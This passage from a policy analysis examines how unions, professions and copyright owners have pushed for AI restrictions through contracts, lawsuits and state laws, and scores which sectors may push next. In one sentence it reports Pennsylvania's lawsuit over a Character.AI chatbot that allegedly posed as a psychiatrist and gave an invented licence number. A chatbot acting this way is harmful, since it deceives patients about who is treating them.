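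| Replica that the studio did not make itself | Consent required; pay open to negotiation | Pay of at least an actor's minimum daily rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a human would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Scripts or performances licensed to train a commercial AI system | No specific duty to notify the union | Studio must notify the union and discuss the licence on request |

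The rule on synthetic performers matters most for jobs, because a studio can use one without any actor's consent. Studios also accepted that an arbitrator may award damages above what a human would have earned in the role. Suppose an actor costs $5,000, a synthetic performer costs $1,000, and the union catches half of all violations. If damages were limited to the actor's pay, breaking the rule would cost the studio $3,500 on average, less than hiring the actor.

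The rule still has gaps. Studios promised only that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer without significant additional value, and an arbitrator would have to decide what that means. The definition also excludes characters with a human voice, so the rule would not cover a generated face paired with a voice actor. Before the talks, the union discussed a fee on synthetic performers, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood. The fee would have resembled the musicians' fund, but the Association of Talent Agents' summary of the terms does not include one.

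Another new term bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. This protects the union's bargaining power, because a studio with a library of replicas could hold out much longer than the record companies did in 1942 by selling stockpiled and reissued recordings.

The clause on training gives writers and actors little control. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) requires a studio to discuss a licence with the guild, "including remuneration, if any", only when an unaffiliated company pays to train a commercial system that the public can use. A studio that trains its own model on its scripts does not have to give notice under this clause.

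SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42 per cent of the actors who voted on the 2026 agreement approved it. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) puts turnout at about 19 per cent, so only about one eligible member in six voted yes. Low turnout may reflect contentment or indifference, so it is weak evidence of how strongly actors feel about AI.

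The actors have sought control and payment more than a ban. In a bulletin on television animation, SAG-AFTRA (2025) told members that they would stay relevant by "working with this technology" and improving their contracts. Their position on fully synthetic performers is closer to an attempt to slow the technology, since no actor owns the synthetic face and can sell permission to use it.

### The dockworkers' contract

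The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, set out to stop automation. Talks broke down in November 2024 after the employers proposed semi-automated cranes. In its *Message to ILA Members Regarding the Breakdown of Negotiations with USMX*, the union replied that automation, "whether full or semi, replaces jobs".

The union had already shown its strength with a three-day strike in October. It then gained the support of President-elect Donald Trump, who wrote that the savings from automation were far smaller than the harm to workers (Fortune, 2024). He was arguing about jobs rather than safety. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), objected that the union wanted to restrict equipment that some ports had used for almost two decades, and called this a move backward (USMX, 2024).

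The two sides signed a six-year contract in March 2025. USMX's *Master Contract* prohibits two things outright:

- fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction";
- remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

Employers may introduce other new technology if they notify the union and negotiate staffing, job protection and training at the port. If the two sides cannot agree within 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The process can take about seven months plus the hearing, so the union can delay and bargain over most machines but cannot veto them.

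The contract also permits remotely operated yard cranes, which stack containers on land. Each new crane must have at least one operator while it serves ships and trucks at the same time. This human-presence rule removes much of the saving in wages. At a semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, employers could assign one worker to several cranes by video, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Employers may still want the new cranes because they can stack containers more densely.

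Before the contract's full text was public, Labor Notes reported that the employers would also add a job for each semi-automated crane already in use. The signed contract instead leaves staffing on existing cranes unchanged.

An employer that introduces technology in breach of the contract must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At the top basic wage of $54 an hour in 2026–27, staffing one post around the clock costs about $473,000 a year before overtime and benefits. The penalty equals the cost of staffing about eight such posts, so an employer that eliminated more could profit from breaking the rule. The union's right to withhold labour if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation is a stronger deterrent.

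The union's president, Harold Daggett, said the deal gave "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. This overstates the protections, because semi-automation can continue. Fortune (2025) described the deal as giving ports more freedom to modernise in exchange for hiring new workers.

Dockworkers also receive money in place of some lost work. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid a royalty of $1 a ton on cargo in containers that union members did not pack or unpack. They added two similar royalties in the 1970s, one of which now funds health care. The new deal removed a limit on the tonnage that earned workers their full share, according to Labor Notes. The union takes 10 per cent of these royalties in dues but only 0.9 per cent of ordinary pay, so its leaders have a financial reason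 to welcome royalties as well as jobs.

The employers argue that modern cranes create work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with rail-mounted cranes, with an equal rise in hours worked. The example shows that a machine can reduce the labour needed per container without reducing total labour at the port that buys it. It does not show that automation raised dockworkers' employment overall, because the terminal's growth may have come at the expense of other ports.

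### Copyright owners

Publishers, authors and record companies have used copyright in a similar way. AI developers copied millions of books, articles and songs to train their models, mostly without asking. Their main defence is fair use, the exception that protected home video recording in the Sony case. Courts have disagreed about how far it extends.

| Case | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
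| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | US federal court in Delaware, February 2025 | Not fair use to copy legal summaries to build a competing research service |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US federal court in San Francisco, June 2025 | Fair use to train on books that the company had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated copies |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Same court, June 2025 | Meta won, but the judge said better evidence of harm to the market could defeat other developers |
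| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court in London, November 2025 | An image model that does not store the pictures is not itself an infringing copy |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Regional court in Munich, November 2025 | A model that had memorised song lyrics infringed copyright |

Bartz led to the largest settlement. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. It also agreed to destroy the files. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so a trial could have cost Anthropic between about $360 million and $72 billion. That risk gave the company a strong reason to settle, even though it had won the part of the case about training.

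The $3,000 therefore compensates for piracy, not for training. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of each book, scan it and train on it without a licence. At $20 a copy, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million. The Meta ruling is more promising for authors because the judge thought a flood of AI-written books could damage the market for human-written ones. Neither ruling binds other courts.

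Most copyright owners have used litigation to obtain payment. The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI and Microsoft for months before suing them in 2023. It asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles, but in 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and one with Meta in 2026 worth up to $50 million a year.

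The record companies changed course even more clearly. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates songs, and sought damages of up to $150,000 for each recording. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. The settlements included plans for licensed services in 2026. Udio's users were worse off under the agreement because they could no longer download the songs they made.

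A deal with one developer has not ended claims against others. In January 2026 Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic a second time, seeking more than $3 billion over about 20,000 songs.

Thomson Reuters is an exception, because it did want to keep a competitor out. It owns Westlaw, the legal research service, and refused to license its material to Ross, a start-up that was building a rival. Ross closed in 2021, four years before the judge ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A copyright owner has more reason to refuse a licence when the buyer wants to replace the owner's product.

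### Laws on digital replicas

A union contract protects an actor only from the companies that signed it, so performers have also asked legislators to protect a person's likeness against everyone.

- Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that protects everyone's voice as well as their name and image. It also covers companies that distribute tools made mainly for unauthorised copying.
- California passed two laws that year. One cancels a contract clause that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the clause does not describe the uses specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union. The other requires consent from the heirs of performers who have died within the past 70 years.
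- New York passed a law in 2025 that makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers.

The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and likeness. People could license this right, which would have exceptions for news, satire and parody. The bill's supporters include SAG-AFTRA, the major record companies, YouTube and OpenAI. The technology companies would gain a more uniform rule, and would get some protection from liability if they promptly remove illegal replicas after a complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that websites would remove lawful parody to avoid being sued.

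These laws protect more than performers' incomes. A fraudster can copy anyone's voice to ask a relative for money, and a fake speech can harm a politician. But the laws are a poor way to preserve acting jobs, because a studio that cannot copy a particular actor can generate a face that resembles nobody. New York requires advertisers to disclose such synthetic performers but still allows their use.

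### Who is left out of the bargain

Critics argue that these agreements protect current members at the expense of newcomers. The dockworkers' wages offer some evidence. In October 2024 a new worker started at $27 an hour, 60 per cent of the top rate of $45. By October 2029 a new worker will start at $30, less than half of the top rate of $63. However, new workers can reach the top rate after four qualifying years, so the lower pay is temporary for those who get enough shifts. Neither wage helps people whom ports never hire because of automation.

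Beginners are also less able than stars to refuse when a studio asks to scan them, because they may fear losing the part. The actors' 2026 agreement requires studios to have an "articulable business reason" for asking, but does not require them to volunteer it. Consent under these conditions may be little more than a formality.

Paid licences can keep out new AI companies too. A $50 million annual licence is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but more than the total revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Large publishers and large developers may find such deals convenient. Freelance writers may receive less of the money, because they often sold their rights years before anyone thought of AI training.

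The reply is that if a company builds a product from someone's voice or book, that person can fairly ask for consent and payment, whether or not the product threatens their job. An unknown singer has the same claim as a famous one. Some members bargain better than others, which is a reason for stronger minimum terms, such as the daily rate that actors won for replicas in 2026.

This reply works less well for the dockworkers, because a crane does not copy a particular person's work. A royalty on containers compensates workers for losing jobs to a machine, which can still be worth paying for. The union can strike if employers stop paying, so the royalty has lasted since 1960 and is a more believable promise than Massachusetts's five-year fund for taxis.

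Contracts also restrict outsiders less than licensing does. A filmmaker who has not signed with the actors' union can use synthetic performers freely, but an unlicensed person in Illinois may not offer AI therapy. The contracts will also expire in 2030, the writers' on 1 May, the actors' on 30 June and the dockworkers' on 30 September. If studios can make popular films without actors by then, a threat to strike will give them much less leverage than it did in 2023. Dockworkers may keep their leverage longer, because importers cannot easily send their cargo around every port from Maine to Texas.

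## Would AI restrictions pass without these industries?

The drivers who kept robotaxis out of Massachusetts and the therapists who sponsored California's SB 903 were restricting a competitor, whatever else they wanted. These cases alone don't show that incumbent coalitions are the main force behind AI restrictions in general. If such coalitions are the main force, trade bodies and unions should often sponsor the laws, the text should follow their drafts, and governments should act soon after their campaigns. States should also seldom pass comparable laws where no incumbent is campaigning. This last test matters most, because an incumbent may support a law that would have passed anyway.

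### Who backs state AI laws

American states passed 136 of 1,136 bills related to AI in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Only 26 of the new laws placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Sixty-five dealt with deepfakes, and 19 set rules only for government's own use of AI.

The table sorts those 26 laws and 26 from 2026 by likely backer. Most of the 2026 laws come from Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), and the rest are prominent laws on chatbots, employment and advanced AI models.

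| Likely backer | 2025 | 2026 | Typical laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed professions | 8 | 11 | Limits on AI therapy and on insurers' use of AI |
| Unions | 0 | 2 | California's limits on AI in firing and in patient care |
| Parents and child-safety groups | 4 | 8 | Safeguards for companion chatbots |
| Consumer and privacy groups | 9 | 2 | Disclosure of AI, limits on pricing algorithms |
| Safety organisations | 1 | 2 | Safety plans and audits for developers of advanced models |
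| No clear sponsor | 4 | 1 | Texas's general AI law |

Each law was credited to a group known to have proposed it or campaigned for it. If no such group was known, the law was credited to the group whose complaint its text most directly addresses. Backers are easiest to identify in California, where official bill analyses list the outside groups that sponsor a bill. For example, the California Medical Association and a service workers' union sponsored the state's 2025 law against chatbots that imply they hold a health licence. The chart in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) also lists sponsors for most laws, but these sponsors are the legislators who introduced the bills.

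This method has serious weaknesses. Inferring a law's backer from its text partly assumes the answer, because a law that benefits therapists may have passed without their help. Many laws also have several backers. The Consumer Federation of America's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) praised the Illinois therapy law, which the table credits to the professions. The federation had already led a coalition, including labour and disability groups, that asked all 50 states to investigate chatbots posing as therapists. The 2026 laws are also not a random sample, and because Manatt covers health care, they probably overstate the professions' share.

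Even so, professions and unions account for only 21 of the 52 laws. Nine of those 21 restrict insurers, for instance by forbidding them to refuse care based solely on an algorithm's output. Doctors gain from such laws, but an insurer's software does not replace the doctor who treats the patient. At most, about one law in five protects someone's work from technology that could replace it.

Counting new laws also misses much of what incumbents achieve. The drivers in Massachusetts won because a provision never reached the legislature, and dockworkers and actors won their protections in contracts. Professions can rely on licensing laws they obtained long ago. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. The state brought the case itself,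 under an existing law that reserved the work for doctors.

The AI therapy laws have similar wording, as the theory predicts. Manatt Health found that state bills on AI in clinical care drew heavily on the 2025 Illinois law. But similar wording is weak evidence of who pressed for the laws, because legislators can copy a neighbouring state without help from a trade body.

The timing of events in California gives stronger evidence. Unions there campaigned for limits on automated management, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025, calling it overly broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). In 2026, legislators passed a new version that bars employers from firing or disciplining a worker solely on an AI system's decision (California State Senate, *The California tech bills passed in session's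 final hours*). That September, Newsom signed limits on AI in firing and in patient care. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) counted the result as a substantial success for unions.

### Public opinion

Politicians may restrict AI simply because voters want them to. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which nine out of ten Americans supported guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86 per cent favoured requiring developers to meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed AI development.

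An earlier survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent testing of AI, found that 56 per cent of Americans would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. It also found that 67 per cent had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems. Fathom has an interest in that result, and few respondents can have known much about such organisations beforehand.

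The Quinnipiac question is better than most because it mentions a tradeoff, slower development. But respondents would not notice any harm from that. People might answer differently if asked whether they would pay more for a taxi ride or wait longer for therapy so that a human could do the work. Support for safety standards is therefore weak evidence of support for human-presence rules.

*Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), a brief from the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy group, treats the state laws as a sign of what Americans want. Broad public support helps explain why legislators of both parties introduce so many AI bills, but it explains less well which ones pass. States considered over 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026 and had enacted 29 when Manatt Health counted them. A majority that wants "guardrails" has not chosen among those bills, so organised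 groups have plenty of room to influence which ones pass.

### Harm to children

Laws on companion chatbots are the clearest case of AI restrictions passing without the backing of a threatened industry. No profession makes its living by providing companionship to teenagers, and parents whose children died after using chatbots have campaigned for safeguards.

California's SB 243, the 2025 law on chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts, also requires operators to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and lets injured people sue. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), presented the law as part of a package on children's online safety.

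Parents did not get everything they wanted. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that, as introduced, would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). James Steyer, head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, complained that industry pressure had turned SB 243 into "basically a Nothing Burger", Newsday reported, while OpenAI praised the bill.

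States kept legislating in 2026, and by midyear Manatt Health had counted 86 chatbot bills and eight new laws in seven states. Six of the eight laws required more frequent reminders for children or for users of companion chatbots, and six required chatbots to detect signs of self-harm or a mental health crisis. New York went further by requiring companies to check users' ages and get a parent's consent for children under 13. Washington State passed a similar companion-chatbot law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

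Most of these laws let a company keep selling its chatbot if it warns users, protects children and responds to a crisis, while the strictest therapy laws reserve the work for licensed people. Colorado also bars insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI, which protects therapists' income more directly than it protects children. Incumbents therefore seem to influence the form a restriction takes more than whether it passes.

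### Local opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. The count is CNBC's, as given in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Its one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

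Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua and four other towns approved outright bans, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

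Residents object to data centres for reasons that have little to do with losing work to AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had fought for years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democratic candidates in Texas campaigned against a data-centre tax exemption projected to be worth $3.3 billion.

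Residents near a proposed data centre are an interest group too, since they bear the noise and the strain on the power grid while AI users everywhere benefit. But they are not incumbents, because they don't sell anything that a data centre would replace. Data centres also bring construction work, so some unions have reason to want them.

The votes are still an imperfect test. They took place in towns where people were already angry enough to demand a vote, so the 40 results do not represent the country. The measures also restrict where companies may build data centres, and residents of a town that bans them can still use AI. Concern about jobs may add to the opposition too. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, introduced a bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in 2026 to halt new AI data centres nationwide.

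### What politicians say in 33 parliaments

In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (September 2026), Chueri and Törnberg looked for the same conflict outside the United States. Their study covers 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026.

The researchers searched for words about AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out 5,317 that connected the technology to work. It recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response they proposed. The model was not given the speaker's party. Across 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

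Most politicians wanted more AI. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 per cent were investment or help with adoption, 21.8 per cent regulation or restriction, 20.6 per cent training, and 2.3 per cent compensation for workers.

Radical-left parties, such as Germany's Die Linke, favoured restriction most clearly. About nine in ten of their speeches that took a view described AI as a threat to workers. Greens were evenly split between restriction and investment. Social democrats, the traditional allies of trade unions, leaned towards investment, as did conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats. The radical right also leaned towards investment, although other research has found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

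These results count against the idea that organised labour is driving governments everywhere to restrict AI, since labour's main parliamentary allies mostly want to adopt AI. But creative and media incumbents do stand out in the proposals for restriction. The largest share of these proposals, 36.1 per cent, concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media, while only 13 per cent concerned matters such as software that manages workers. The copyright, creative and media proposals make up about 8 per cent of all the responses (0.361 × 21.8).

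The breakdown by topic is exploratory, and human coders did not check it as they did the broad categories. The study left out speeches that did not connect AI to work, so it cannot compare incumbents with parents or residents. It also covers speeches rather than laws, and may miss lobbies that get their way in private without anyone speaking for them.

### The AI industry's money

AI companies, like incumbents, have a concentrated interest in whether restrictions pass, because they would lose a great deal from them. They spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

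The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the victory gained Leading the Future little. In November its affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data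 Center Darline".

The election doesn't clearly show what voters think about AI. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, which suggests that the swing to the Democrats mattered more than anyone's position on AI.

White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election. Most of the super PACs' money came from cryptocurrency companies. They spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, according to White's later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

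The AI industry has done better with legislatures than with voters. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, the federal Department of Justice supported the lawsuit, and in May the state replaced the law with a weaker one that omitted this duty. The governor had wanted changes since he signed the original, so the lawsuit was not the only cause. Texas legislators also removed most of the duties on private companies from the state's general AI bill before passing it in 2025.

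This opposition changes incumbents' prospects of getting AI restricted. Margarine buyers had no organisation of their own and relied on cotton and soybean growers to argue for them. Rich companies have lobbied against AI restrictions from the start, which helps people who benefit from AI, at least where their interests match the companies'.

### Do AI developers want regulation that shuts out rivals?

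Andreessen has accused the largest AI companies of being bootleggers themselves. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", he said in a 2023 podcast (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He argued that they wanted protection from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, through rules so burdensome that only a firm with many lawyers could comply. His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

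Yandle, who coined the comparison, made a similar argument in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. His main evidence was the May 2023 Senate testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who proposed an agency that would license AI systems and could withdraw their licences. Microsoft soon endorsed licensing, and Google called for regulation too. Yandle thought Altman might be sincere but noted that an established company could help write the standards that later firms would have to meet.

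Congress did not create a licence to build AI, which would have been a powerful barrier to entry. The states instead passed laws that mostly exempt small companies. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to large developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation.

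Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A company would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach the threshold, which would cost almost $140 million. If complying cost $1 million a year, that would be less than 1 per cent of the training cost. A start-up with a small model would pay nothing. The threshold will apply to more firms as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise it.

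The companies also disagree with each other. Brockman is helping to fund a campaign against state rules, while Anthropic supports the opposing network and endorsed SB 53. The charge fits Anthropic better, because it published a safety plan before the law required one and so had little to change. But such a rule burdens other large developers, not the start-ups in Andreessen's account.

Andreessen has interests too. His firm invests in technology start-ups, and when he made the accusation he sat on the board of Meta, a very large company that was releasing models for anyone to download. He could still be right about licensing. The laws passed so far are better evidence that some developers prefer rules they can easily meet than that smaller rivals have been shut out.

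### Where incumbents matter most

Without the threatened industries, states would probably still have passed most of their laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes and advanced models, and towns would still have rejected data centres. But states would have fewer rules that reserve work for people.

AI therapy is the hardest case to judge. Reports of chatbots posing as therapists gave legislators a reason to act regardless of what the professions wanted. Tennessee and Idaho responded by banning this impersonation, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Illinois and Maine went further and reserved therapy itself for licensed professionals. Therapists practise in all four states, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. We would need to compare their campaigns to learn how much they influenced the stricter laws.

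| Area | Role of incumbents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in Massachusetts | Decisive | The governor dropped her proposal after unions objected |
| Ports, film and television | Decisive | The restrictions are in contracts that unions negotiated |
| Copyright | Decisive | Owners bring the lawsuits and sell the licences |
| Automated firing in California | Probably decisive | Unions campaigned for the limits and returned after a veto |
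| AI therapy | Contributory | Evidence of harm prompted action, but some laws also reserve the work |
| Insurers' use of AI | Contributory | Doctors and patients both lose when insurers refuse care |
| Legal advice | Marginal so far | No bar association is known to have proposed New York's bill |
| Companion chatbots | Marginal | Parents and child-safety groups led the campaigns |
| Advanced AI models | Marginal | Safety groups led, and AI developers were on both sides |
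| Data centres | Marginal | Residents objected to bills, land use and pollution |

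## Which sectors will push for AI restrictions next?

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won limits on AI in a new contract in late 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). Other groups will probably make similar demands, but campaigning for a restriction does not guarantee getting one. Call-centre workers are highly exposed to AI but have little power to stop it, and radiologists have little reason to use the considerable power they have.

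### A scoring method

The scores below use seven questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Six cover the conditions that helped explain past successes and failures, with slow growth and low use combined into one question. The seventh is how far AI threatens the work.

Three questions concern whether a group will push for a restriction:

- Threat: 0 if AI does little of the work, 1 if it does some tasks or does the whole job only in trials, 2 if companies already sell it as a replacement.
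- Organisation: 0 if no union or association speaks for most of the group, 1 if a union covers a minority, 2 if a large body has a record of winning laws or contracts.
- No share in the gains: 0 if the incumbents can profit from the technology, 1 if only some can, 2 if the gains go mainly to employers or outsiders.

Four concern whether the group can win a law or a regulator's rule:

- Entry: 0 if anyone may do the work, 1 if the law reserves part of it, 2 if the law reserves the central task or requires a qualified person to be present.
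- Safety: 0 if a mistake costs customers little, 1 if it can cost them a lot of money or do indirect harm, 2 if it can injure or kill.
- Location: 0 if employers can easily move the work abroad, 1 if the members live in relatively few places or can work remotely within the country, 2 if they live in nearly every legislator's district.
- Unfamiliarity: 0 if most customers routinely use the substitute, 1 if many use it for part of the work, 2 if hardly anyone does.

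A group that scores 5 or 6 points for pushing will probably campaign for a rule that keeps people in the job, and one that scores 3 or 4 will probably ask for conditions on how employers use AI. A group with a lower score is likely to stay quiet, as is any group that scores zero for either threat or organisation, whatever its total. A score of 6 or more for winning suggests a good chance of success, and a score of 3 or less suggests a poor one. These cut-offs are judgements, and a single point can change the prediction.

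How much AI threatens a sector is the hardest question to score. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compared a well-known 2017 ranking of jobs by automation risk with evidence of current AI agent use, and found a correlation of only 0.33. Tire builders were ranked as high-risk but show little use of agents, while management analysts were ranked as low-risk and show a lot. Newer tests measure AI's abilities more directly. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But a model may be able to do a task long before an employer relies on it for that task.

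The index in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) treats a legal requirement for an accountable human as a barrier to full automation. That may help predict employment, but including it in the threat scores here would be circular, because the scores are meant to predict such laws. They therefore depend mainly on whether companies already use AI for the work.

### Pharmacists

So far, AI has taken over more of the work around pharmacists than of their central task, which is checking that each patient gets the right medicine. In Utah's trial, Doctronic's AI sends the prescriptions it renews straight to pharmacies, marked as coming from an automated system. *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency* (Alfred, 2026) reports delays, incorrect information and privacy concerns after the chain adopted AI. Pharmacists get 1 point for threat.

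Pharmacists get 2 for organisation, because hospital pharmacists and independent owners each have a national association. They get 1 for having no share in the gains, because owners and employees are in different positions. Douglas Hoey, who heads the independent owners' association, wrote in NCPA's *Dear AI, Please Don't Kill Us* (2026) that AI was becoming an important tool for efficiency and that customers might value human contact even more. Employees may be blamed for AI's mistakes without sharing in the profit. In Britain, an official of the Pharmacists' Defence Association warned that pharmacists could become "liability sinks", people held responsible for a machine's mistakes that they had little chance to prevent (Bone, 2026: *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*).

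That makes 4 points for pushing. For winning, pharmacists get 7:

- Entry, 2. State laws reserve dispensing for pharmacists and people they supervise. A 2026 bill from the Kentucky Legislature (2026) defines dispensing to include the "final verification" of a prescription.
- Safety, 2. The wrong drug or dose can kill.
- Location, 2. Nearly every district has a pharmacy.
- Unfamiliarity, 1. People ask chatbots about medicines, but hardly anyone gets medicines without a pharmacist's involvement.

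The scores suggest that pharmacists could win a restriction but will ask only for conditions for now, and their recent behaviour is consistent with this. State pharmacy boards adopted five resolutions at their national meeting in May 2026, and their association's summary mentions vaccines, inspections and community health workers but not AI (NABP, 2026). ASHP, the hospital pharmacists' association, wants laws against deepfakes that impersonate pharmacists (Drug Topics, *ASHP Adopts New Policies Around Misinformation and Vaccine Access Gaps*, 2026). Another ASHP policy describes AI as having "tremendous potential" (Becker's Hospital Review, *From AI to residencies, ASHP passes 16 new policies*). ASHP also wants pharmacists to lead the design and testing of AI tools (HCN, *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*).

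Individual pharmacists are more worried than these policies suggest. Almost three-quarters of respondents to a British survey had some concern about AI in their work, although 49 per cent felt positive about it (Krol, 2026, *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice*). Only about 140 people answered, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

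Two pharmacists responded differently to the Utah trial in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). Mohamed Jalloh thought it unwise to let AI renew prescriptions, especially for psychiatric drugs, because a sudden event in a patient's life may call for a different dose. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy, hoped that pharmacists would get at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as the AI has. He pointed out that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's system, can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing a drug for it. Pharmacists who agree with Nau will ask for more authority before they ask for a ban.

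This would probably change if a large chain let AI make the final check alone. The threat score would rise to 2 and the push score to 5, and pharmacists would probably ask for a rule requiring a human to be present.

Such a rule could be justified. Suppose 1,000 wrong prescriptions reach the final check, where a pharmacist misses 10 per cent of them and software misses 5 per cent. The pharmacist alone would let 100 through and the software alone 50, but together they would let through only 5 if their misses were unrelated. If pharmacists came to trust the software and stopped looking closely, the number would rise towards 50. A regulator could test whether this happens by adding deliberate errors to the queue.

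### Software developers

Developers get 2 points for threat, because companies sell AI agents that write, test and repair programs. On Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's predictions, one professional forecaster calls software development "#1 on the chopping block". Developers get no points for organisation, because few belong to a union and no professional body bargains for them or controls who may enter the trade.

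Software developers also get no points for being excluded from the gains of AI. A developer with AI tools can build alone what once required a team, and many developers own shares in the companies that employ them. Graduates who cannot find a first job may feel excluded, but they are even less organised than senior developers.

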